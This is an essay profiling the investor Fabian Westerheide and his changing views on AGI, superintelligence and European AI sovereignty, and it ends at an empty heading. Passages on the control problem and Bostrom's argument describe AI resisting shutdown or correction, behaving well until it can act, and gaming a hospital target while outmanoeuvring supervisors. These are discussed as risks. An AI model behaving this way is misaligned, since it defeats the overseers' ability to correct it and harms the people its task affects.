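# Fabian Westerheide on artificial general intelligence and its risks

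## Who is Fabian Westerheide, and how did the singularity lead him to AI?

Fabian Westerheide is a German investor, author and conference host who works in Berlin. He founded Rise of AI, an event series that began in the mid-2010s with ten people discussing the singularity, a hypothetical point after which machines drive progress too fast for humans to foresee or steer. The series has since grown into an annual conference for Germany's AI industry. He has invested in AI companies since 2014, and in 2024 he published a book on Germany's future with AI.

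Westerheide is not an AI researcher. Rise of AI's *Fabian Westerheide*, his official biography, lists a bachelor's in business administration from Münster and a master's in strategic and international management from St. Gallen. In a January 2026 podcast interview (A Beginner's Guide to AI, *Europe Is Falling Behind in AI*, 2026), he said the early German AI scene had consisted of "researchers and dreamers", and that he was more the dreamer.

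### Career and commercial interests

Westerheide came to AI from Berlin's startup business. In *Interview with Artificial Intelligence Expert, Entrepreneur, and Venture Capitalist, Fabian Westerheide*, Williamson traces his start to Team Europe, a company builder whose ventures included the food-delivery service Lieferheld. Champions Speakers, an agency that books him for talks, lists him as an early-stage investor at Point Nine Capital from 2010. From 2012 he ran Wunsch-Brautkleid.de, an online marketplace for new and second-hand wedding dresses.

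Westerheide's AI career began in 2014 with Asgard Capital, the investment arm of his family's holding company. In 2016 he became AI coordinator at the Bundesverband Deutsche Startups, the German startup association, and in 2023 he became a founding partner of AI.Fund, which finances European AI founders. In Oak Business Consultant's undated podcast *Bridging the Gap Between Founding and Investing in Startups*, probably from 2023, he said he had personally made 50 to 70 investments over 15 years. The Cyber Security Speakers Agency's *Fabian J. G. Westerheide* lists two AI companies among them, Merantix and Micropsi Industries. He recalled that when he had earlier tried to raise a larger AI fund, family offices and state pension funds told him AI would never come.

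His book is called *Die KI-Nation*. AI Speakers Agency's *Fabian Westerheide* gives the title in English as *The AI Nation: Between Dystopia and Utopia*, dates the book to 2024 and describes it as a strategy for German leadership in an economy that runs on AI and no longer on fossil fuels. None of the agencies that advertise the book names its publisher.

He also says he advises governments. AI for Humans, the company behind the conference, lists the European Commission, the German parliament, the Chinese ministry of technology and the German defence and foreign ministries as institutions he advises. CSA Speakers adds the European Space Agency. These lists come from his own firm and from agencies that sell his lectures, and they give no dates, contracts or results. They are decent evidence that he moves in these circles, but only weak evidence that he has influenced policy. Schmeiss (2019),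 an outside source, interviewed him as an investor and AI expert for *The German AI startup landscape*, a Berlin research institute's study of AI entrepreneurship.

All of this gives him a commercial interest in AI's growth. He earns money if the AI companies he invests in succeed, and he sells conference tickets, advice and lectures. One booking page, *Fabian Westerheide Keynote Speaker, Virtual Event Speaker*, lists a guide fee of £7,500 to £12,499. When he tells company owners that they have "no excuses" for not using AI, as he did on the 2026 podcast, he is talking about the market in which he invests. He told Oak Business Consultant that he does invest to get money back, but that money is a tool and not the reason he does it, and that he avoids gambling and trading companies on principle. That may well be true, but he still has a commercial interest, which is relevant when judging his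 predictions that AI will be enormous.

### Why he chose AI

On the 2026 podcast, Westerheide gave three reasons for his fascination with AI. He had always been "a nerd loving science fiction", he wanted to do something meaningful with his life, and he was sure that AI would have a huge effect on society, a subject that had occupied him since boyhood, when he already liked to imagine a better world. His interest in science fiction extends to his hobbies, which include live-action role-play. He told Oak Business Consultant that he had spent a week acting out the rebuilding of society after a nuclear disaster, and joked that he was preparing for the moment when the AI wins.

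According to Williamson, Westerheide had been selling wedding dresses and decided that he wanted work with some impact on himself and on society. But in the same interview he also said that in 2013 and 2014 he felt "the beginning of another wave of something big" and looked into it, which sounds like an investor's motive. His wish for meaning and his interest as an investor are hard to separate, since Asgard Capital and the singularity meetup date from about the same time, and all these explanations come from interviews he gave roughly a decade later. He is also imprecise about dates. In 2026 he placed the decision about 15 years back, which would put it before the wedding-dress company.

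Westerheide told Oak Business Consultant that the meetup began because he read a book in 2013 that he wanted to discuss with other people. The transcript gives the book as "Ray Swell about the similarity", which is almost certainly a garbled reference to Ray Kurzweil on the singularity. Kurzweil, an American inventor, has written two books on the subject, but only *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had been published by then. If so, Westerheide came to the subject through Kurzweil's optimism about merging with machines. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that made the dangers famous, came out in 2014.

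### The vocabulary

Five terms recur in everything that follows, and people use most of them loosely.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, is not an AGI because it can only play Go. A system that could draft a contract, plan a factory and then learn an unfamiliar trade would be an AGI.

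Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined **superintelligence** in his 2014 book as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Such a machine would outdo the best physicists at physics and the best diplomats at diplomacy.

Researchers have since set a higher bar for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that beats large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

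They see a continuum between the two levels. Their guide is a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, and such a scale doesn't require a sharp line. A system at expert level in all areas would fall somewhere in the middle. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, because current models already are.

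A machine that outclassed every individual expert, but not an entire research field, would satisfy Bostrom's definition but not theirs. "Superintelligence" in a talk from 2016 can therefore refer to a less capable machine than it does in a paper from 2026.

Some people expect an **intelligence explosion** to carry AI from the first level to the second. The hypothesis is that AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, self-reinforcing gains in capability. For example, a model might produce better training data for its successor, which would then produce even better data for the next model. Genewein and colleagues think a modest version of this is plausibly happening already.

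The **singularity** is the point at which such progress would escape human foresight and control. Vernor Vinge, the writer and scientist who coined the term in 1993, defined it in Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) as "the rise, via technology, of superhuman intelligence". He said he would be surprised not to see it by 2030, if it was possible at all and no catastrophe ended civilisation first.

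In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity is a point where an equation has no finite answer. Hyperbolic growth can lead to one. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at a fixed interval, but in hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with the quantity. If capability *x* followed the equation d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², each doubling would take half as long as the previous one. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, and the equation would reach a singularity at the end of the second year. Genewein and colleagues point out that people now use the word for any very fast takeoff, including ones without this property. Sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, since friction in finite systems usually bends the curve into an S long before the singular point.

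The **control problem** is how to ensure that an AI more capable than its makers does what they intend. For example, a hospital might tell such a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system might do it by making registration so awkward that patients give up. With ordinary software, someone would notice and fix this, but a system that can predict and outmanoeuvre its supervisors might prevent them from doing so.

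### From ten people to a conference

According to Rise of AI's own history, Westerheide asked in 2014 whether the singularity was close and started a transhumanist meetup group to find people who wanted to talk about it. (Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits.) Ten people then met in early 2015 at c-base, a Berlin hackerspace. AI for Humans dates this ten-person meeting to 2014, and a May 2024 item in Rise of AI's *News and Pressroom* places his first AI meeting ten years earlier. Most likely he founded the group in 2014 and it first met a few months later, but his own organisations have published both dates for the meeting, so the date remains uncertain.

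The ten decided to invite more people, as well as experts who might have answers. The first public evening under the Rise of AI name took place in 2016, titled "the Singularity might be closer than you think". Five speakers, including the neuroscientist Danko Nikolic, gave their views on AI, posthumanism and science fiction.

The second evening is better documented because the invitation that Rise of AI sent to the Berlin Futurists group is still online. The event took place on 18 August 2016 at Betahaus, a coworking space, and had 100 seats, with admission by invitation only. Westerheide had twenty minutes for the welcome. Anish Mohammed, who had worked as a doctor and a cryptographer, then spoke on the ethics of algorithms, brain-computer interfaces and the privacy of thoughts on the way to the singularity.

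The other guest was Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, with a talk subtitled "Why Elon is Wrong". He criticised the approach of OpenAI, which Elon Musk had helped to found the year before. He thought it wrongly assumed that people can regulate AI or build a friendly one, and feared that the project would speed AI up without giving any real protection. He expected that within a hundred years most intelligent entities would be patterns of thought on silicon whatever anyone did, so he thought it better to work towards versions of the singularity in which human thought patterns survive. The control problem was therefore on the programme from the beginning, in a fairly fatalistic form. These were McConaghy's opinions, and hosting him does not show that Westerheide shared them. But the talk confirms, from a document of the time, that the singularity already preoccupied Westerheide's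 circle and that he did not add it to his story later.

The waiting list for the two evenings passed 2,000 names, more than Westerheide could organise for. He turned to Veronika Westerheide, now his wife, who had ten years of experience in events and whom he knew from Team Europe. Together they launched the conference in 2017 at Berlin's Technikmuseum. Rise of AI reports this attendance:

| Year | Guests in Berlin | Online audience |
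|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 350 | – |
| 2018 | 650 | – |
| 2019 | 800 | – |
| 2020 | – | 1,800 |
| 2022 | 160 | over 900 |
| 2023 | 223 | over 1,000 |
| 2024 | 300 | 1,600 |

As the event grew, the original question took up less of it. The 2018 conference had three stages and an exhibition. The 2019 conference had workshops and four stages, named AI Future, AI Applied, AI Evolution and AI Unicorns (investors' slang for startups worth more than a billion dollars). The Westerheides planned for 2,000 guests in 2020, but the pandemic made them switch to online conversations and a hybrid summit in November. The conversations ranged from the future of warfare to "Building a money printing machine with AI".

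The conference never returned to its large format. On the 2026 podcast, Westerheide described the present conference as a curated, private event with a live stream for about 300 people, a figure he later gave as 350. He remembered the earlier version as a conference "for thousands of people", but the highest in-person attendance that Rise of AI reports is 800, in 2019. His description better fits the plan for 2020 and the online audiences. The purpose also changed. He said the large conference was there to tell people that AI was coming, whereas guests at the small one already work with it. They include founders, members of parliament and the occasional 14-year-old who has built something in robotics.

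## What did he say about superintelligence before large language models?

In March 2017 Westerheide told a committee of the German parliament that a superintelligence would be quite unlike human intelligence, and that the topic would "definitely" become relevant again within five to ten years. He did not predict when such a machine would exist. He spent far more time on funding for startups and never used the word "singularity", although his meetups had begun with that topic.

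### The talks

Superintelligence is also the last topic of Westerheide's *AI is eating our world*, a 13-minute talk at TEDxHeidelberg. According to its published description, the talk is about a world where people and intelligent machines live side by side. In this account, AI first enters vital parts of daily life and machines replace human jobs. AI then challenges human thinking, art and culture, and "what comes after" is superintelligence and the singularity.

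The description gives no argument, date or probability for that last step, and it is a blurb that someone else may have written for him. It is good evidence that he placed superintelligence at the end of this sequence, but it doesn't show why. The talk probably dates from 2017 or soon after, since the description already refers to Rise of AI as an annual conference.

The record of his appearances at his own events is similarly limited. Rise of AI's archive lists five from 2016 to 2018: a short introduction to the 2016 event, the talks "Human Coexistence with Machines", "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" and "AI Has Finally Arrived", and an hour-long panel on the implications of AI. The organisers file all five under "AGI & Future of Intelligence", and four also under the future of work. Otherwise the archive gives only titles and lengths, so it shows his topics but not what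 he claimed about them.

### The parliamentary hearing

His claims are much clearer in the records of a public hearing on AI and robotics that the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs held on 22 March 2017. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2017) lists him as AI coordinator of the startup association. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 85. Sitzung* (2017) is a verbatim transcript, and Westerheide's *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2017) gives his written answers to the committee's questions.

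Three other experts spoke. Frank Kirchner ran the robotics centre of the DFKI, Germany's national AI research institute. Enno Park, who hears with a cochlear implant, had founded an association for people interested in merging with technology. Matthias Spielkamp represented AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making.

Park was the first to bring up superintelligence. He said that believing one would arrive within a few decades was a matter of faith, though nobody could rule it out, and suggested that a European agency might watch for signs of it. A member of parliament then asked whether AI might make people stupider, as cars had made them less fit. Kirchner thought this was a real danger, but said no student who had got through the first two or three lectures was afraid of superintelligence. Westerheide replied that he respected the thought experiments. He cited a YouTube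 video by "Sam Harrison", evidently the American writer Sam Harris, for the idea that a superintelligence will one day see us as ants. He said we could only hope that it would not trample us on the way.

He then gave his own version, asking what you would do if you could go on learning without limit, had unlimited ambition and could get into every database in the world. He said that a machine like that, which an army might build on purpose, would produce something that people today cannot even understand. He called superintelligence an intelligence "sui generis" (of its own kind), because machines see the world differently. For example, he said a machine will never recognise what a chair is, since it cannot sit on one. This example is weak, because a machine that cannot sit could still learn that people sit on chairs.

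He also used the word "superintelligence" loosely. In his opening statement, he translated "narrow artificial intelligence" as "focused superintelligence", by which he meant systems that beat people at driving, share trading or Go. Within an hour or so, he was also using the word for a mind beyond human understanding.

### When he expected it, and why

Westerheide wrote that no AGI existed yet and that it was the next "evolutionary" stage after narrow AI. He said it would abstract and teach itself new skills from small amounts of data, like a motivated and ambitious person. In the same answers, he also set a different standard, saying that an AGI is complete only when nobody can tell it from a human. He suggested the Turing test, in which a person converses with an unseen partner and judges whether it is a machine. He also listed the Voight-Kampff polygraph, a fictional device from *Blade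 Runner*.

Language models have since learned to converse well enough to pass for people, so by the conversational standard AGI is arguably here. But they needed enormous amounts of text to do it, so they don't meet his other standard, learning from small data.

He thought AGI was possible mostly because of trends. Processors were getting cheaper and more powerful, the world's data was nearly doubling every year, and deep learning had made a breakthrough. Engineers now trained systems instead of programming them. He also had about 3,000 to 4,000 narrow AIs in his database, almost all of them less than four years old, and expected 10,000 to 20,000 within another three or four years.

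Most of this is evidence that narrow AI was booming. Having twenty thousand programs that each do one task does not mean that a single program can do them all. His better evidence was research that Google DeepMind had published a week earlier on systems that build up memories. As he described it at the hearing, the software learns one game and uses that knowledge to learn the next. This is relevant to generality, though games are much narrower than the full range of human work.

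He also wrote that the dependence on large amounts of data was shrinking every month. Kirchner (2017) disagreed in his own written answers. He said that researchers had worked for decades on learning from a single example without solving it, and that methods requiring large amounts of data would dominate until someone did. Kirchner was right that those methods would dominate, since language models came from using far more data. But a trained model can now learn a new task from a handful of examples, so the ability Westerheide described did arrive, through a method he expected to decline.

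Westerheide expected systems that can work with very little data "in the foreseeable future", and linked this to AGI. His figure of five to ten years was only for when superintelligence would be worth discussing again. Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat, took it as the time until superintelligent machines existed, and Westerheide did not correct him.

In his firmest forecast, he considered it "extremely logical" that an AI would found a GmbH (a German limited company) within ten years, so by 2027, and that nobody would be able to identify a human behind it. He gave no probability for any of these forecasts.

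### Hopes and fears

The benefits he expected came from ordinary automation. He expected efficiency to bring customers lower prices, companies higher profits and the state more tax. He thought people would live longer, have more freedom and work less for the same prosperity. His most detailed example was self-driving cars. He cited estimates that humanity could stay just as mobile with a seventh of its vehicles, which would mean cleaner air, fewer traffic jams and cheaper land in cities. He named no benefit of superintelligence, which is surprising because he had probably come to the subject through Kurzweil.

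The same cars were one of his main worries. If people needed far fewer of them, suppliers and manufacturers would shrink, and he called the German car industry the biggest risk to the country's prosperity. He listed 28 occupations that AI would affect, from dishwashers to surgeons and software developers. He expected productivity to rise and companies to gradually hire fewer people, rather than machines taking over whole jobs overnight. The state would therefore have to change its tax and welfare systems to share out the gains. He was inconsistent about who would suffer most. In one answer he said Germany's high level of education protects it better than other industrial countries, but in the next he said the effects do not depend on education.

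He feared foreign dominance even more. He argued that an AI system learns while it is in use, so a company that enters the market six months early may gain the equivalent of years of experience. This leads to monopolies, he said, which shape politics, armies and society. Without European systems, Germans would have phones that "think Chinese" and cars with American values. He asked the committee for policies that would plainly have helped investors like him: more funding, less regulation and a European fund of 50 billion euros that would invest alongside private investors.

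He was more relaxed about weapons. He said, without naming a source, that technology had reduced deaths in war. He thought it was better to lose metal and electronics than a soldier, but said he could not speak openly because companies in his portfolio were developing products in this field. Later in the hearing, when a Green member asked which areas should be off limits to machines, he said he wanted a human to decide wherever life and death were at stake.

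### How much of Bostrom's argument he used

Westerheide cited Bostrom once, at the end of his written answer on ethical norms, where he recommended the German edition of *Superintelligence* for further reading but did not summarise it. He did not mention Kurzweil there or at the hearing. In response to a question about merging humans with machines, he recommended novels by Jens Lubbadeh, Ramez Naam and William Hertling.

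Bostrom's case for danger has four main premises:

- **Possibility.** Machines can reach human-level general intelligence.
- **Self-improvement.** Such a machine could help to design better machines, and soon leave humans far behind.
- **Mismatched goals.** High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not care about what people care about.
- **Resistance to correction.** A machine with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches it off or rewrites it, so it has a reason to prevent this, and perhaps to behave well until it can.

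If all four hold, people may get only one chance to set the goals of the first superintelligence, and they have to solve the control problem before they build it.

Westerheide stated that human-level AI is possible. His colleagues at the hearing were more doubtful, but their arguments were weak. Kirchner argued that people can only automate what is Turing-computable, meaning what a step-by-step procedure can carry out. He thought human beings are not Turing-computable, so anyone who believes in superintelligence must believe that people are machines. But a machine can beat people at a task without working the way they do, as AlphaGo had already shown. Kirchner also conceded that no law of nature rules out superintelligence.

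AlgorithmWatch's *Antworten auf den Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2017) relied on Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is true under all interpretations. AlgorithmWatch took this to mean that machines, unlike people, cannot establish that "Socrates is a man". But that sentence is true because of a fact about Socrates, and people cannot derive it from pure logic either, so the theorem does not distinguish people from machines. AlgorithmWatch also denied that artificial creativity exists, while Westerheide wrote that AI could be very creative, which has turned out to be closer to the truth.

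Westerheide only assumed something like self-improvement. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the original idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a sufficiently smart AI rewrites itself. Westerheide's machine learns without limit but doesn't rewrite itself, and nothing in his account makes it better at learning. A machine that merely accumulates knowledge may run into diminishing returns, whereas one that improves its own design could speed up. He did describe a runaway process of this kind in markets, where an early lead produces a larger one.

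He and Bostrom differ mainly on the premise about goals. The ant comparison depends on that premise, since people who build a road over an anthill have nothing against ants and simply want a road. But when Westerheide spoke for himself, he said that an AI has the values of those who train it, which is why he wanted European systems. If he is right, the danger is that the wrong people will give a machine their values. Bostrom worries that nobody will succeed in doing so, in which case it makes little difference whether the machine is built in Europe or China.

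Petra Sitte, a member of the Left Party, put almost exactly this problem to the experts. She described a Robert Harris thriller in which a trading program manipulates share prices and an airliner crashes because the crash suits the program's market position. Westerheide answered that hedge funds already behave much like this, that AI is "the slave of humanity", and that a machine as yet has no motives and does not care about good or evil. This does not answer the scenario, because Harris's program can do harm without malice if it has a target and a way of reaching it that nobody thought to forbid. Westerheide came closer when he added that a machine does what people have trained it to do, but that mistakes happen in training. If he had followed up that remark, he would have arrived at the control problem.

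He did not discuss the possibility that an AI might resist correction, for example by trying to stay on. When Jarzombek asked when it would become wrong simply to switch an AI off, Westerheide recalled a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to be racist and sexist. Microsoft had shut it down, and "that worked". He expected shutdown to become harder because of people and the law. He said that switching off software harms the company that owns it, and that as people build machines into their bodies, switching off the machine might kill the person. He expected the law to end up treating AIs like companies.

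His one proposal for safety was to give machines a "do not harm humans" principle, a phrase from the committee's questionnaire, now rather than in ten years. He wrote that nobody was working on this, although a few lines later he praised OpenAI and a British initiative on AI ethics. Bostrom would have objected that the principle, though easy to state, is very hard to specify, since a machine would need to know what counts as harm. Westerheide was also pessimistic about oversight, because companies and armies control these systems and the systems' reasoning is a black box. He accepted that superintelligence is possible and might be dangerous, but left out most of the reasoning that leads Bostrom to that conclusion.

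### The forecasts after nine years

Westerheide gave no year for AGI or superintelligence, so nobody can check his views against the forecasts experts make in 2026. Vinge's forecast of 2030, in Think:Act Magazine, was bolder, and people will soon be able to judge it.

Westerheide predicted that the subject would return between 2022 and 2027, and it has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. He has since said "We are now in the singularity", which Dengel disputes in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*. Dengel writes for Kirchner's old institute and warns against the hype, but the institute now has to argue about a subject that Kirchner had told parliament was still far off. Park had advised the committee to leave superintelligence until it was really necessary, and Westerheide deserves some credit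 for seeing that this would not take long. The deadline for his forecast about an AI that founds its own company is a few months away.

### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

Park's reason for that advice was that superintelligence distracts from real problems, such as poor education, drivers who lose their jobs and badly paid workers who clean up data for supposedly automatic services. AlgorithmWatch has since developed the objection at length. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that AGI receives far too much attention while existing systems already need governing. They criticise Silicon Valley executives and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They do not mention Westerheide, although Spielkamp sat on the same panel as him in 2017.

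Loi and colleagues object partly to the arithmetic used to compare extinction risk with other causes. If ten trillion people might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million counts as saving ten million lives, which is more than any hospital could save. They reply that such probabilities are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that the calculation leaves no room for rights or dignity. They also object to technological determinism, because people who treat AGI as certain to come stop asking whether they want it and discuss only how to cope with it.

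The criticism of determinism fits Westerheide much better than the ones about arithmetic and crowding out other subjects. He described AGI as the next step of an evolution, and wrote that since we cannot stop the change, we should drive it ahead of us. He never considered that a parliament might decide against building such a machine. The criticism about arithmetic does not apply to him because he made no such calculation. He did not crowd out other subjects either, since he spoke eleven times at the hearing and discussed superintelligence once.

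The best reply to AlgorithmWatch needs to count only people alive today. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German-language discussion paper from an effective altruist foundation, that risks of this size deserve serious attention even if their probability is low. About eight billion people are alive today, so a one per cent chance that all of them die amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The one per cent is a guess, as Loi and colleagues would point out, but so is the zero per cent that a government assumes when it ignores the risk.

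Governments can often regulate a harm after it appears, but if a superintelligence resisted correction, they would have to act beforehand. Westerheide made a simple version of this point when he asked for a do-not-harm principle before it was urgent. Much of the preparation would also help with present harms, since an authority that can inspect a black box for discrimination is better placed to inspect it for something worse. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on superintelligence could inform each other in theory, but they think this fails in practice because longtermists rank extinction above everything else. Their objection is a good reason to reject that ranking, but not to stop preparing.

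## How did his emphasis change, and did language models cause it?

Westerheide's conference talks had turned from AGI to geopolitics by 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so language models did not start the change. They did alter his argument, because once European companies relied on American models, their dependence on American chips and data centres was easy to see.

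### Twelve talks

The best evidence for the timing is Rise of AI's list of the twelve talks he has given at its events. The organisers put up to three topic labels on each talk. The main ones are distributed as follows:

| Label | 2016–2018 (5 talks) | 2019–2026 (7 talks) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI & Future of Intelligence | 5 | 1 |
| Society & Future of Work | 4 | 2 |
| Geopolitics & Sovereignty | 2 | 7 |
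| Policy & Regulation | 0 | 5 |
| Startups & Venture Capital | 1 | 4 |

"AI Has Finally Arrived", the last talk before 2019, looks like the turning point. It is labelled both AGI and geopolitics, and the only later talk with the AGI label is "State of AI 2025".

Most of the later talks can be dated reliably. The 2019 talk has its year in the title, and the conference programmes date the next four to 10 May 2023, 15 May 2024, 14 May 2025 and 6 May 2026. Of the two undated talks, "The Next Decade of AI" is almost certainly from the November 2020 summit, since it is listed as a summit talk, and "Opening: Global AI Strategy" probably opened the 2022 conference. The 2019 talk is enough to place the change before ChatGPT.

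These labels come from Westerheide's company and show what the talks emphasised, not what he believed. Every talk except the eight-minute introduction of 2016 has exactly three labels, so some talks may lack the AGI label only because three other topics took up more time. But the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If six AGI labels were placed at random on twelve talks, the five earliest talks would all get one in only 7 of 924 possible arrangements, or less than one per cent.

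Geopolitics was not a new interest either, since he had already warned parliament about foreign dominance in 2017. On the January 2026 podcast, he dated the start of the AI race to about 2016, the year of AlphaGo, and said the Chinese government was then committing 100 billion to AI (he named no currency). The main change by 2019 was that he had stopped emphasizing AGI, most likely because of his audience. Ten people in a hackerspace can spend an evening discussing the singularity, but founders, sponsors and members of parliament want to hear about money and rules. This explanation is an inference from the dates, as he did not explain the change in the interview.

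### What he discussed from 2020 to 2025

During the pandemic, Westerheide held about twenty online conversations with guests. According to Rise of AI's announcements, about eight were about business, such as how to build an AI company or use AI in a factory, and the rest covered subjects ranging from face recognition to the pandemic. He discussed Europe's lack of a strategy for military AI with Ulrike Franke, a defence researcher, and control over data with Damian Boeselager, a member of the European Parliament. A conversation with the currency trader Raul Glavan was planned to cover AIs that earn money while people sleep, inequality, and an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need.

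His older interests, which had been the main programme four years earlier, still came up in two of the conversations. The American economist Robin Hanson came to talk about a society of human brains copied onto computers. Mario Brandenburg, a Free Democrat in the German parliament, agreed to answer questions such as what would happen if you could upload yourself or if machines had citizens' rights, in a session the organisers advertised as a chance to "go crazy".

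The agenda for the May 2023 conference, the first after ChatGPT, gives little sign that language models had revived Westerheide's interest in AGI, though a revival should have shown there. Rise of AI's *Agenda* (2023) describes his opening talk only as an overview of the global AI landscape and the year's trends, and its labels are enterprise AI, geopolitics and regulation. Hahn (2023), however, wrote in *Rise of AI*, a report for the German technology site heise, that questions such as the singularity no longer seemed remote.

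The closing keynote came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German AI pioneer who has wanted since his teens to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself, so the conference had not dropped the subject. But most of the speakers Hahn quoted were more worried about the EU's draft AI Act and Europe's shortage of large models. Another talk was about using neuropsychology to reduce people's fear of AI.

The 2024 programme was similar. Rise of AI (2024) announced panels on European language models, Europe's "AI dilemma" and the arms race in defence, but none of the published titles mentioned AGI or superintelligence. The hosts wrote that AI could bring "the next Golden Age for humankind" and that their mission was to support a European AI ecosystem. The Wi-Fi password, however, was "Singularity2045", and Kurzweil has long predicted the singularity for that year.

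*Die KI-Nation* came out at about the same time. The Cyber Security Speakers Agency says it gives guidance on using AI ethically and effectively. The agencies describe the book as being about national strategy, though its subtitle, "Between Dystopia and Utopia", would suit one about superintelligence. They don't mention AGI, when it might arrive or whether it would be dangerous. That is weak evidence about the contents, since the agencies write these descriptions to sell lectures to companies and might well leave out a chapter on human extinction.

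His press work fits the same pattern. Startbase lists fourteen Business Insider pieces from September 2024 to May 2025 that appear to form one series, although only two of the summaries name him. They cover AI agents, schools, health, bureaucracy, defence startups and the German parties' election manifestos. None of the titles or summaries mentions AGI.

The AGI label then returned for "State of AI 2025", a 17-minute talk, and was gone again in 2026. There is no published summary of the talk, so what he said about AGI's timing or dangers is unknown. Rise of AI's *2025* gives the conference theme as "Good News from Europe", which doesn't suggest a warning. AGI was also in the news that year. By the end of it, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), an investor's survey of the field, joked that technology executives had dropped AGI and rebranded their mission as superintelligence.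 Any summary of AI in 2025 would have had to mention AGI, so the label is weak evidence that his old interest had revived.

### The interview of January 2026

Westerheide's fullest recent statement is his interview with Dietmar Fischer on A Beginner's Guide to AI. The machine-generated transcript is garbled in places. For example, "We lost the game" follows a broken half-sentence, though Fischer also took him to mean that the AI race might be lost. The show's episode notes confirm several of the other quotations, including those about American chips and dystopia.

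Westerheide said that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of AI computing power and AI startups worth over a billion dollars. Europe runs its AI on American chips and on the clouds of the American companies with the largest data centres. He compared Europe to a child whose teacher calls it smart but lazy.

He blamed several things for this:

- **Capital.** He has raised three funds and found it painful. He said 95 per cent of the money sits with family offices and insurers, who prefer bonds and property. He thinks it takes a thousand founders to get a hundred companies and one big winner, and Europe doesn't fund the thousand.
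- **Research.** European researchers are not entrepreneurs, he said, whereas MIT and Stanford now mostly educate people to start companies.
- **The state.** German offices still run on Excel and paper, and no party in parliament has an agenda for a future with technology. He complained that the government repairs bridges and schools when it should pay for chips, quantum computers, energy grids and computing clusters.

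His main remedy is technological sovereignty, meaning that Europe could run essential technology without foreign suppliers. He would rather kick the Americans out "before they abandon us". He still accepts buying American chips, because the buyer then physically has them, but he thinks Europeans should own the data centres. He wants governments to require companies such as Daimler and Deutsche Bahn to use European clouds. These companies would then press SAP, the German software group, which would have to replace Microsoft with a European partner. Startups would get funding, investors would pick the winners, and Europe would have its own suppliers.

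Guaranteed demand could well help the existing European cloud projects, which Westerheide dismissed as too expensive and too slow. Their prices are high partly because they have few customers, and the high prices keep new customers away. A rule that brought in large customers would break this circle. But it would also protect suppliers from the competition that might make them better, and customers would pay the high prices while they waited for improvements. As an investor in European AI companies, Westerheide would receive some of that money.

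His price comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. He said that using an American model through an API, an interface to a model on the supplier's machines, can cost five euros a month, while hosting your own model starts at 15,000 euros. But an American company hosting its own model would also need expensive hardware. The fair comparison is between an American API and a European one, such as the API from Mistral in Paris.

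He also said the tax system depends on people's work and should instead be built on productivity, "especially from the AI". He wanted the state to give people an unconditional basic income and let them decide what to do. He did not specify a tax rate, a level of payment or a way to measure how much of a company's output is due to AI.

This proposal depends on sovereignty more than he made clear. Suppose an insurer in Munich uses an American model to save five million euros in wages and pays the supplier two million. Germany can tax the remaining three million as profit, but the two million is revenue for an American company, and the state also loses income tax and social contributions on the wages. The more of AI's value goes to foreign suppliers, the harder it is to fund a basic income from AI.

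Because he expected nothing from the government, he told people to start on their own. He said they should learn the tools, let ten AIs do their job, feel no shame about it and work less. This is good advice for a freelancer or company owner, but an employee whose job ten AIs can do may lose it and then need the basic income that Westerheide does not expect the government to introduce. He ended by recommending twelve hours a day with one's family and twelve hours using AI to improve the world, which may not mean working less.

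### An optimist in a dystopia

Westerheide, who founded a singularity meetup, called himself "an optimist living in a dystopian world". He was talking about politics, not machines. His example was Trump's America. He also feared that Europe would break up into small states pushed around by larger powers, like those of Germany before Prussia united it. He wants a United States of Europe, but thinks only a war would bring it about, and he does not want the war. His optimism lies in gathering 350 people each year who want to change something.

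Westerheide mentioned the singularity once, as a topic of the early meetups, and did not bring up AGI or superintelligence. The interview was about Europe's competitiveness, so this alone doesn't show that he had lost interest. Fischer is known for asking guests whether machines will take over as in *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but he did not ask Westerheide. Fischer announced a longer interview with him for the following weeks, where the question would have fit.

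Westerheide came close to the control problem on his own when he asked listeners to imagine an AI that no longer answers a single prompt but "runs for days straight". Someone worried about that problem would ask who checks what the AI does during that time. He concluded instead that it would need immensely more computing power and that Europe should build the data centres. Language models thus shifted his attention from his 2017 fear of phones that "think Chinese" to the number of computing clusters in 2026.

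### Is China ahead?

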